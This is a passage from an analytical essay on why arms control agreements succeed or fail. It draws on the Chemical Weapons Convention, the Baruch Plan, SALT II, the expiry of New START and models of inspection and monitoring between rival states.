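Bush's other proposals that day suggest why he drew the opposite conclusion. He wanted members to stop trading weapons-related materials with countries that stayed out, and called for a target date for finishing the treaty. Between 10 and 20 countries besides the superpowers allegedly had chemical weapons by 1989. Getting as many of them as possible to join probably mattered more to the United States than keeping the last 500 tons, especially since its own exception gave them an excuse to refuse. A shared worry about third states therefore explains this treaty better than it does the test ban. Khrushchev had avoided talking about China's bomb, but in 1990 Gorbachev promised in writing to help bring every country capable of making chemical weapons into the convention.

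The Gulf War thus probably changed American policy on two important points and made other governments hurry to finish the convention, though most of its text had already been written.

### Ageing stocks and a fading enemy

The United States had already decided to destroy most of its chemical weapons. In 1985 Congress agreed to pay for new "binary" weapons, which keep two less poisonous ingredients apart until the shell or bomb is on its way to the target. In return it required the army to destroy the old stock by 1994, a deadline that later slipped to 1997. The army estimated that the destruction would cost $2.7 billion. Bernauer thought Bush's 1989 offer contained nothing new, because the law already covered 80 to 90% of the stockpile.

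This supports the sceptics' view that states give up weapons they can do without, but only for the older chemical weapons. The Bush administration wanted the new binary weapons enough that in the autumn of 1989 it considered asking to keep making them after the convention took effect. In December Bush offered to drop that demand if the Soviet Union accepted his plan for the stockpiles. By then the new artillery shell was behind schedule and technical problems had delayed the main bomb, which must have made the binary weapons easier to give up.

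Economic weakness may have encouraged Moscow to stop making chemical weapons in 1987, but money explains little else about the treaty, and by 1992 Russia's economic weakness was an obstacle to it. Some Western delegations had warned in the 1970s that chemical disarmament might cost more than it saved, and the difficulty of destroying Russia's weapons nearly prevented an agreement. The Soviet government had built a destruction plant near Chapayevsk, but people living nearby objected and it never opened for that purpose. In February 1992 the Russian foreign minister told the conference that his country might not meet the ten-year deadline. He also wanted to convert some weapons factories to civilian production instead of demolishing them. The negotiators allowed a slower start, a possible extension of five years and some conversions under strict inspection.

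The end of the Cold War mattered more, chiefly on the American side. Supporters of the binary programme had argued that the United States needed modern gas to deter the Soviet Union from using its own. NATO estimates of the Soviet stockpile had reached 300,000 tons and sometimes 700,000. By the end of 1989 the United States had reportedly cut its estimate to about 50,000 tons. Moscow had declared that figure two years earlier, and Soviet experts thought it roughly equal to the American stock. A smaller threat from a friendlier country made it much easier for Bush to renounce retaliation. The collapse of the rivalry cannot explain the Soviet concession of August 1987, which came more than two years before the Berlin Wall fell. Nor can parity, because Western governments then believed the Soviet stock was far larger than their own.

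### Why chemical companies helped write the rules

American chemical companies, some of which had made poison gas in the First World War, lobbied successfully against ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The Office of Technology Assessment dates their change of position to the Vietnam War, when protests over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced them that military work could ruin their reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned over 90% of American capacity, began supporting a ban in 1978. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they would lose no business, and they wanted a say in the inspection rules before diplomats settled them. Bernauer thinks the industry took little interest until about 1987, when a treaty suddenly looked possible. The association adopted its formal policy in October 1987, two months after Shevardnadze's speech.

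Companies most feared losing trade secrets. In February 1989 the United States held a trial inspection at a private plant to test whether inspectors could work without disrupting production, and other countries ran similar trials. That September, officials from 66 states met industry representatives in Canberra, and companies with about 95% of the world's capacity promised to help. Industry experts then advised the negotiators regularly in Geneva. The final rules allow companies to cover sensitive equipment. For plants that make the lower-risk chemicals, they also limit visits to 24 hours and require five days' notice.

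The companies also asked for more inspections. The draft concentrated on plants that handled listed chemicals, most of which were in Western countries. In June 1991 the industry proposed random visits to any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. This would spread the burden of inspection and make it harder to hide production in an ordinary factory. The American government liked the plan at first, but then realised that it would open some secret military sites to routine inspection. The negotiators adopted part of the plan.

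The companies made the rules more practical and removed a likely source of opposition in national parliaments, but they did not cause either superpower's concession. In FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*, the head of the manufacturers' association tells the Senate that his members had put the inspection rules through "live-fire tests over and over again".

### What was ready before the politics changed

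Several of the main provisions were years older than the concessions that made a treaty possible.

| Provision | First agreed or drafted | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on development, production, stockpiling and transfer | US-Soviet agreement, 1979 | Kept |
| Ten years to destroy stocks | US-Soviet agreement, 1979 | Extension allowed, 1992 |
| Permanent inspectors at destruction sites | Soviet acceptance, 1984 | Procedures largely settled, 1987 |
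| Challenge inspections without refusal | American draft, 1984 | Soviet acceptance, 1987; access rules, 1992 |
| Different rules for chemicals according to risk | Swedish proposal, 1985 | Three lists of chemicals |
| Destruction of all stocks whoever joins | Bush's concession, 1991 | Kept |

Von Wagner wrote that on the vast majority of matters he only had to record solutions that the delegates had already reached or nearly reached. Within months of the Soviet change of policy in 1987, negotiators had largely agreed on how to verify the destruction of weapons, because they had been discussing the details for years. After Bush's concession, they took 16 months to complete the 190-page text. In 1971 the superpowers had taken only four months to produce identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty did not provide for inspections.

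Having a draft ready did not make governments want a treaty. Moscow accepted the American article on challenge inspections more than three years after it was presented in Geneva, just as it accepted Reagan's zero option only under Gorbachev. Some of the preparation also turned out to be wrong. The negotiators had long assumed that countries would destroy their weapons in equal yearly amounts, but had to abandon that schedule in 1992 because Russia could not start in time.

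## Crises, parity and strain that led to no agreement

The conditions that preceded these six treaties also occurred when rivals signed nothing or signed a treaty that never took effect. In each case, some obstacle stopped governments that seemed to have good reason to agree.

### Fiscal strain: the Hague conference of 1899

In August 1898 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited other governments to a conference on halting the growth of armaments. His finance minister, Sergei Witte, had pushed him to do so for financial reasons, according to the online economics library Econlib. Witte thought a ten-year halt would bring the leading military states down to Russia's level, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The Russian programme, described in the encyclopedia article *Hague Conferences*, included a freeze on the size and budgets of armed forces and a ban on weapons more advanced than those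 already in use.

Twenty-six governments met at The Hague in May 1899. On 1 July The Spectator reported that the German military delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, had denied that armaments were crushing the nations and asked whether Germany had ever been more prosperous. The magazine believed the plan to limit arms had already failed. The delegates agreed on laws of war and banned the use of a few weapons, such as expanding bullets, but set no limit on any army or navy.

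A freeze would have relieved Russia but given Germany nothing it wanted. Strain on one rival is not sufficient, and it may encourage a richer rival to wait. In 1921, by contrast, Britain and Japan were both short of money, and Congress did not want to pay for the American ships. But strain on every side is not sufficient either. The League of Nations held a disarmament conference in 1932, during the Great Depression, when nearly every government needed to save. Saving money could not reconcile the French and German demands. Jacobson explains that France insisted on having stronger forces than Germany, while Germany wanted forces at least close to equal.

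Fiscal strain may still make agreement more likely when it affects all the main competitors and they do not disagree about who should be stronger. A poor state's offer can also fail today. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the limits of New START, the last treaty on Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons, but the United States never formally replied. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer 2026), a study for the think tank Chatham House, says cost was probably the main reason for Putin's offer.

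### Exhaustion: the Baruch Plan of 1946

The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, and when the war ended the American public wanted its soldiers home. The two countries still reached no arms control agreement in 1946, which suggests that exhaustion alone is not enough to produce one.

On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would control the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, starting with uranium mines, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Baruch based his plan on an earlier American report but added penalties. According to *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI, violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later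 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

Neither government was ready to do without the bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that comparing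 Soviet with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation".

Inspection would probably have prevented an agreement anyway. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called it "the basic issue" in a telegram of 26 June 1946 (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). In November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies, but only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The American plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan asked it to give up both before the United States had decided whether to proceed.

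Exhaustion made an agreement harder in one respect. Zaidi and Dafoe note that after the United States had shrunk its army, officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. A country tired of keeping millions of men under arms may welcome a weapon that seems to replace them, whereas battleships in 1921 had offered no substitute for soldiers.

People also drew different lessons from the two world wars. Many blamed the arms race for the first, but after the second, according to Jacobson, Western governments were more inclined to blame Britain and France for having had too few weapons to deter Germany. Exhaustion is therefore not enough to produce an agreement. It probably helps only when people think arms caused the war and when the weapon at issue is expensive to keep.

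### Leadership change: 1953 and 1977

Zaidi and Dafoe cite a historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. When he died in March 1953, his successors were more accommodating on some matters. They said that any dispute with the United States could be settled peacefully, and by July they had helped to end the Korean War. On 16 April Eisenhower, three months into his presidency, offered limits on armed forces and international control of atomic energy under inspection, in a speech that *Pravda* printed in full. Although both countries had new leaders, they agreed on no limits, and in August the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb.

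The new Soviet leaders were fighting one another. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, was under arrest by the end of June, and Khrushchev did not push aside his main rival, Georgy Malenkov, until 1955. Nobody in Moscow could safely have made a large concession to the Americans. Eisenhower wanted deeds first, including a settlement in Korea and free elections in a united Germany. Moscow was unlikely to agree to the elections, especially after using tanks to put down an uprising in East Germany that June.

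President Jimmy Carter's first attempt at arms control failed for nearly the opposite reason. He was secure in office and asked for too much. In November 1974 his predecessor, Gerald Ford, and Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok on the outline of a successor to SALT I. It allowed each country 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. Two months after taking office, Carter sent his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, to Moscow to propose much deeper cuts, which would have lowered the 2,400 limit to between 1,800 and 2,000 and halved the number of the heaviest Soviet missiles, to which the United States had no equivalent. Vance also brought a more modest alternative, but Brezhnev rejected both within days.

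Brezhnev had overcome resistance at home to get the Vladivostok terms, and Carter was reopening them. Carter had also annoyed Soviet leaders by announcing his aims in public and writing to the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov, but they would probably have rejected his proposal for its terms alone. The treaty he and Brezhnev signed in 1979 was much closer to the Vladivostok terms than to Carter's proposal, and let the Soviet Union keep all its heavy missiles.

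A change of leader is thus not enough to produce an agreement, and it can set negotiations back. Gorbachev had the authority to overrule his generals, which Malenkov lacked, and unlike Carter he led the country that had to make the concession still needed for an agreement. A new leader who meets both conditions may well make an agreement much more likely, but many new leaders do not meet them.

### Crisis: Berlin, the Middle East and the anthrax letters

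In June 1961 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to settle the status of West Berlin on his terms. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall on 13 August. On 25 September Kennedy proposed a disarmament plan to the United Nations. According to the text at the Miller Center, the plan would proceed in balanced stages meant to give no state a military advantage, with an international organisation carrying out "true inspection" at each stage. In late October American and Soviet tanks faced each other a short distance apart at a crossing point in Berlin for most of a day.

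The Berlin crisis of 1961 led to no arms control agreement. Both governments reacted to the danger by arming. Kennedy had asked Congress in July for more than $3 billion in extra military spending, and Khrushchev exploded his 50-megaton bomb two days after the tanks withdrew. The testing was part of his pressure over Berlin, so he could hardly stop it while he still hoped to win there. The dispute over Berlin remained unresolved when the crisis ended, whereas the Cuban crisis ended with the Soviet missiles being withdrawn.

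The next serious nuclear alert arose from the war that began when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. On 24 October, with an Egyptian army surrounded, Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that if the United States would not join him in enforcing a ceasefire, he might have to consider acting alone. That night the United States put its forces around the world on a higher state of alert. Moscow did not match it, and the danger passed within days. Four months earlier, the two governments had promised to consult each other about conflicts of this kind, in an agreement that Jacobson lists among the accomplishments of arms control.

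Nixon and Brezhnev did sign the protocol to the ABM Treaty the following July, and it later took effect, so 1973 is not a clear-cut failure. But the alert is not needed to explain the protocol, because neither country had built its second site and Congress had already refused to pay for one around Washington. The most important negotiations, on long-range missiles, produced no treaty for another five and a half years. Their main difficulty was how to compare Soviet missiles, which were larger, with American ones, which carried more warheads in total. The October alert did not make that comparison easier. American officials could also conclude that the alert had worked, which would give them a reason to value strong forces.

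Diplomats spent more than six years drafting a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories. They had plenty of evidence that the convention needed it, since the Soviet biological weapons programme had come to light and United Nations inspectors had uncovered another in Iraq. In July 2001 the American government rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, blame "major powers" in general for blocking the protocol. Several governments disliked parts of it, but only the United States rejected the text outright.

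In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Fear of another attack did not persuade Washington to reconsider its opposition to an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, and in December it proposed ending the negotiations altogether. The letters had made biological attack seem more likely, but they gave the government no reason to think that inspectors would prevent one, and they made its own secret research on defences more important.

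The war scare of 1983 was another crisis that no treaty followed for years, so crises are not sufficient. Many specialists still expect one to be needed. Ten of the more than thirty arms control experts Messmer contacted replied, and as a group they thought new agreements between Washington and Moscow would most likely come out of a crisis. Most of them had Cuba in mind, which is the most favourable example, and they might have been less hopeful if they had been thinking of Berlin. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has so far done more to end talks than to start them. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Washington responded by breaking off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow.

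A crisis may still make an agreement more likely if, as in 1963, it also settles or at least cools the dispute that caused it, and a draft agreement that needs no difficult inspections is already available.

### Parity: SALT II and the end of New START

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Congress had asked for equal numbers after SALT I, and the treaty set the same ceilings for both countries, starting at 2,400 missiles and bombers and falling to 2,250. Parity in launchers was no longer in doubt, and the two governments had agreed on how to define it in a treaty.

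SALT II needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Critics, including Henry Jackson and Paul Nitze, argued that the treaty's equal totals hid a Soviet advantage in heavy missiles. In the late summer of 1979 a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba delayed the debate. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote. The vote was never held, so the common claim that the Senate rejected SALT II is wrong, and nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the invasion. The Senate did reject the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, after what Dodge describes as a full floor debate. In 1984 Jacobson still counted SALT II among the treaties that Washington had promised to respect without ratifying.

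SALT II is good evidence that parity helps negotiators agree on terms but is not enough for a treaty to take effect. Senators had to be convinced that the two sides were equal, and they could choose whichever measure of equality suited their opinion of the treaty.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because, by Messmer's account, it no longer wanted American inspectors to visit. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) that President Trump had at first called Putin's offer to keep the limits for another year a "good idea". After the expiry, an American official complained to the Conference on Disarmament about Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover,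 and about the growth of China's arsenal.

China was the main reason for refusing another treaty between two equals. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 4 February that real arms control was now impossible without China. Two days later, China's disarmament ambassador replied that China would not join negotiations at this stage and that the United States and Russia should cut first. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, twice as many as in 2020, while the United States had about 3,700.

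The parity explanation predicts China's refusal, since it resembles Moscow's response to Johnson's proposed freeze in 1964. But judging by the same figures, parity could take a very long time to reach. Messmer points out that American strategy depends on being able to strike an enemy's nuclear forces, so a large Chinese increase would lead the United States to build more too. Parity is also harder to define among three powers, because if Washington insists on matching Russia and China combined, neither can be its equal.

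On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to the declaration reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They set no date for it and proposed no limits. Trump said that morning that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates, but as of December there were no negotiations with either country, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). If China agrees to a limit while its arsenal is still much smaller, that will be strong evidence against the idea that parity must come first.

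### What stood in the way

Most of the failures had more than one cause. For each failure, the table lists the obstacle that would probably have prevented agreement by itself or, in two cases, a pair of obstacles that are hard to separate.

| Occasion | Condition present | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hague conference, 1899 | Fiscal strain in Russia | Germany saw no need to stop competing |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Exhaustion | Both sides wanted the bomb, and Moscow would not accept inspection |
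| After Stalin's death, 1953 | New leaders | A struggle for power in Moscow, and the dispute over Germany |
| Berlin, 1961 | Crisis | The dispute over the city continued |
| Nuclear alert, 1973 | Crisis | No agreed way to compare missiles |
| Carter's proposals, 1977 | New leader | The cuts fell mainly on Soviet missiles |
| SALT II, 1979 | Parity | Afghanistan, before a doubtful Senate could vote |
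| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Known cheating, then the anthrax letters | Washington would not accept the inspections |
| New START, 2026 | Parity, fiscal strain in Russia | China stood outside |

The proposed causes of agreement act on different obstacles. A government that loses its lead may conclude that it cannot win an arms race, but foreign inspectors remain just as dangerous to it. Fear and poverty don't make inspectors less dangerous either, which is why the Baruch Plan and the protocol of 2001 failed over much the same problem in very different times. A new leader can accept inspectors, as Gorbachev did, but cannot make a third country join. Whether a crisis or a new government would help a future negotiation therefore depends on what is blocking it.

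Sceptics of arms control have a simpler explanation, which accounts for only some of these failures: hostility blocks agreements, and they follow when it eases. Keith Payne's foreword to Dodge's study quotes the strategist Colin Gray's joke, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" The explanation fits Berlin and SALT II, which failed because of Afghanistan. It does not fit 2001, when Washington was on fairly good terms with Moscow but rejected the protocol for reasons of its own. It also fits 2026 poorly. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describes Trump's relations with Xi and Putin as increasingly close, yet he had let New START lapse without answering Putin's offer.

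## What the cases share and what databases of agreements show

No single explanation fits all six agreements. In the table below, "yes" means a condition came before the decisive concession and good evidence connects the two. "Partly" means the condition affected only one side or some of the weapons, or the evidence for its influence is weak. "No" means it was absent or made no visible difference.

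| | Washington, 1922 | Test ban, 1963 | SALT I, 1972 | Biological weapons, 1972 | INF, 1987 | Chemical weapons, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Parity | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Exhaustion | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Fiscal strain | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Leadership change | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
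| Low military value | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Shared worry about a third state | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| First serious proposal | December 1920 | April 1959 | January 1964 | August 1968 | November 1981 | 1972 |
| Years from proposal to signature | 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | About 20 |
| Leading suspected cause | Naval budgets, 1921 | Cuba, October 1962 | Equal ICBM numbers, end of 1969 | American renunciation, November 1969 | Gorbachev, March 1985 | Gulf War, early 1991 |
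| Decisive concession | December 1921 | July 1963 | May 1971 | March 1971 | February 1987 | May 1991 |
| Years from cause to concession | Under 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.2 |

Several of these scores are debatable. The Gulf War gets only "partly" as a crisis because it was a victory rather than a near-disaster. SALT I gets "yes" for parity based on missile numbers alone. It gets "partly" for a third state because Moscow feared China and Cameron argues that both superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their dominance. The 20 years for chemical weapons would be nine if counted from the American draft of 1984.

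Each of the five main explanations gets a "no" for at least three agreements, so none is necessary. The failed negotiations had already shown that none is sufficient. Low military value is the only row without a "no", but that is weaker evidence than it looks. Negotiators tend to start with what they can most easily give up, so almost any bargain will include something that one side could do without. The United States, for instance, had stopped adding missile launchers five years before SALT I froze their number. Governments can also get rid of a poor weapon without a treaty, as Congress told the army to do with its old chemical weapons in 1985. Without a count of such occasions, nobody can say how often low value leads to an agreement.

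The gap between the leading suspected cause and the concession is never more than about two years, partly because historians look for causes in the years just before a decision. The time from proposal to signature, a median of five years, is more informative because nobody chose the proposals for being recent. In all six cases, the government that gave way had first held out against similar terms, for about three weeks in Japan's case and more than five years in Moscow's case over the missiles in Europe.

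Six cases are too few to show much about seven conditions. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and six agreements can illustrate at most six of them. A condition could also precede all six agreements by luck. If it has no effect on arms control and is present half the time, the chance of this is 1 in 64. With seven such conditions, the chance that at least one precedes all six is about 10%. For a condition that is present 80% of the time, as tight budgets may well be, the chance of preceding all six by luck is 26%.

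Even these figures overstate the evidence, because the agreements were not independent of one another. Five of the six were mainly bargains between Washington and Moscow, and Moscow made four of the six decisive concessions. We may therefore learn more from them about the Soviet Union than about rivals in general.

### When inspection reveals too much

None of the six agreements required a government to admit inspectors whom it still considered too dangerous, a shared feature that is not among the seven conditions. Battleships, atmospheric tests and missile silos were visible from outside. The United States did not care enough about biological weapons to insist on inspection. The INF and chemical treaties allowed inspections, but their rules protected other secrets.

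Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of this problem. They reject the common view that states race simply because each fears that the other will cheat in secret. A state could remove that fear by letting its rival look, so what needs explaining is why it refuses. In the model, one state might arm and another watches it. The watcher offers better terms in their dispute in return for restraint, and withdraws them if it catches the other state arming. Restraint pays if

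δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which a cheater would lose. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment, k is the cost of arming, and δ, a number just below 1, discounts future payoffs. The left side is the expected punishment, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

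In an invented example without discounting, S is 20, G is 50 and k is 2. If a round of arming has a 20% chance of success, the temptation is 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8, and the watcher needs at least a 25% chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the state can build the weapon more quickly, so that the chance of success is 40%, the temptation rises to 18 and the watcher needs at least an 83% chance of detection.

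Monitoring also has an upper limit. If the monitoring state gets too much access, it would rather exploit the military secrets it has learned than keep the deal. If that limit is below the minimum needed to deter cheating, no agreement can work. If spies and satellites are enough to deter cheating, the rivals can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspectors. If they are not enough but some safe level of inspection is, the rivals can make an open deal. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can arm.

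One implication is that if inspections revealed only cheating, rivals could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Another is that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter more when nobody else has any. But a ban can also be easier to check, as the INF Treaty showed.

The best evidence for the theory comes from Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to the palaces where Saddam lived and to the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work and guarded him. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether the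 inspectors' demands threatened the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Negotiations between the world wars also fit this pattern. In 1932 the British Admiralty wrote that the number of ships and the size of their guns needed no inspection, because there could be no real doubt about them. Armies and air forces were harder to check, since factories could switch from making airliners to making bombers. France insisted on inspectors, but British ministers feared that they would expose Britain's military weakness, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then stop believing Britain's promise, in the Treaty of Locarno, to help it against a German attack. The problem of inspection is a second reason the disarmament conference of 1932 failed, besides the quarrel over how strong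 Germany should be.

The Cold War evidence is harder to interpret. Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded where Johnson's 1964 freeze had failed because satellites had improved enough to make a closed deal possible. But the Soviet Union had also caught up in missile numbers during those years, so comparing the two negotiations can't separate the effect of satellites from that of parity. Better satellites explain how Washington could trust a limit on silos, but they explain less well why Moscow, which had refused the freeze, changed its mind.

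In the INF talks the United States at first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", but later decided that it could not accept them itself. American officials then designed a sensor for the gate of one Soviet factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This Soviet change depended on who was in charge, since Gorbachev's government judged the risk differently from its predecessors. The danger of inspection is therefore partly a matter of opinion, and a researcher who knows that a treaty followed may too readily conclude that the danger was mild.

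The rivalries that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. That figure shows that the inspection problem arose in very expensive rivalries, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the problem caused. Inspection was the main obstacle, or one of two, in only two of the nine failures from 1899 to 2026, the Baruch Plan and the biological weapons protocol. Coe and Vaynman would reply that opposition at home often has the same source, because legislators distrust treaties that inspectors cannot enforce. This fits the Senate's doubts in 1963 about a test ban with three inspections a year, but it fits SALT II less well, since the Senate critics objected to heavy Soviet missiles.

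### The surge of inspections in the 1990s

If Coe and Vaynman are right, governments should rarely agree to intrusive inspections. Tefera and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University in Sweden to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups by type of oversight. The strongest agreements give an outside body rights of access, while others rely on governments' own reports or only provide for consultation. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

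Most of the agreements with verification come from a short period. Governments made 17 of them in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. Tefera and colleagues conclude that verification requires trust between states at a time when both are very vulnerable.

That is one possible reading of the dates, but other things changed at about the same time. The Soviet Union collapsed, relations between the former rivals improved, and inspectors had gained experience under the INF Treaty. We cannot tell from a rise and fall within one period which change mattered. The test ban also shows that states can verify some agreements even when they trust each other very little.

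The categories also need care. Tefera and colleagues list SALT among the achievements of independent inspection, although neither of the 1972 accords had inspectors. They also treat a lack of oversight as a political choice that leaves a treaty fragile. But some treaties may lack formal oversight because each party can already see whether the others are complying, as with battleships in 1922. Coe and Vaynman would call these closed deals, and they may be easier to enforce than treaties that rely on governments' own reports.

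### Why doubt can help

Coe and Vaynman's model explains which deals are possible better than it explains when leaders try for one. Vaynman's own work addresses timing by generalizing the argument that Gorbachev's arrival made Washington less sure that Moscow would cheat. In this theory, a new leader or an outbreak of unrest can unsettle any firm belief, hostile or friendly, about a rival.

Vaynman calls the path from hostility "risking", and it leads to agreements with heavy monitoring. The path from friendship is "hedging", in which a government becomes less sure of an informal understanding it had relied on and asks for a written agreement with light monitoring. Neither path requires anyone to know whether the new leader is a reformer.

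A small example shows why moderate doubt about a rival can make an inspected deal worthwhile. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a government if its rival keeps it, but the government loses 20 if the rival cheats unobserved. Light monitoring subtracts 1 from the deal's value and cuts the loss from cheating to 11. Heavy inspection subtracts 3, mostly because it exposes secrets, but catches cheating early enough to cut the loss to 2. The table gives the expected value of each kind of deal, compared with zero for no deal.

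| Believed chance that the rival will cheat | Informal deal | Light monitoring | Heavy inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −17 | −9.9 | −3.8 |
| 50% | −5 | −1.5 | +1 |
| 20% | +4 | +4.8 | +4.6 |
| 10% | +7 | +6.9 | +5.8 |

If the rival has a 90% chance of cheating, even a deal with heavy inspection is not worth making: 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −3.8. At 50%, its expected value is +1, while the other deals still have negative values. The government does not have to trust its rival, because a deal with heavy inspection breaks even when the chance of cheating is about 58%. A rise in that chance from 10% to 20% makes light monitoring better than an informal understanding.

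The example also shows a difficulty with the theory, because when the chance of cheating falls from 90% to 50%, the government becomes both less certain and more optimistic, and either change could explain why it signs. Hedging is a better test because the government signs a formal agreement even though it has become more pessimistic about its rival. This should not happen if leadership change matters only because it brings better leaders.

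The statistics broadly support Vaynman's theory. Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, which preceded the book, tested it on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, controlling for other influences. The type of monitoring depended on how hostile the two states had been before, as the theory predicts. The book's analysis compares pairs of states, counts changes in cabinets as well as changes of top leader, and measures unrest by demonstrations, riots and strikes. It includes pairs that signed nothing, so it avoids the mistake Geddes criticised of looking only at successes.

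Even so, the increased likelihood of an agreement may be low. Agreements are rare, whereas cabinet changes and protests occur somewhere every year. Even if each new leader doubles the odds of an agreement, most will not be followed by one.

The six agreements give the theory mixed support. The INF Treaty and Moscow's acceptance of chemical inspections fit for the same reason. The test ban fits poorly, because all three leaders were already in office when Moscow refused the same text. SALT I and the biological weapons ban fit only if protests against the Vietnam War count as the relevant unrest. The protests might count, but no known Soviet document shows that they made Moscow less sure of American intentions.

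### Whether money moves the stronger side

Lippert and Becker (2025) tested fiscal strain more directly in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*. They examined 29 European agreements on conventional weapons since 1918 to learn when the stronger party accepted a loss of relative power, which it did in only seven. They expected a shortage of resources to be necessary but not sufficient for such a concession, and combined it with two other conditions: whether the stronger party saw its region as calm, and whether it saw the military balance as unstable.

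Their theory correctly predicted the result for 23 of the 29 agreements, one more than someone would get by always guessing that the stronger party would keep its advantage. The theory was more useful for finding the exceptions. It identified four of the seven, but also wrongly predicted an exception in three other cases. One of the three exceptions it missed was the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935. Lippert and Becker suggest that in such cases the stronger side saw little harm in making concessions because it kept other military strengths that the agreement did not cover.

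This modestly supports the fiscal explanation. It fits Japan's reasoning in 1921 less well than it may seem, because Japan, though short of money, was the weaker party. All 29 cases ended in agreement, so they cannot show how often a government under financial pressure failed to get one, as Russia did in 1899.

Other studies examine whether agreements last. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert 2024) scores 22 agreements from 0 for failure to 1 for success, based on how long they survived and whether the parties went to war. Lippert used qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies combinations of conditions that regularly go with a result. The study tested four conditions (rivalry between great powers, limits on a country's total forces, a demilitarised area, and an outside body with real authority) and found that none was necessary for success.

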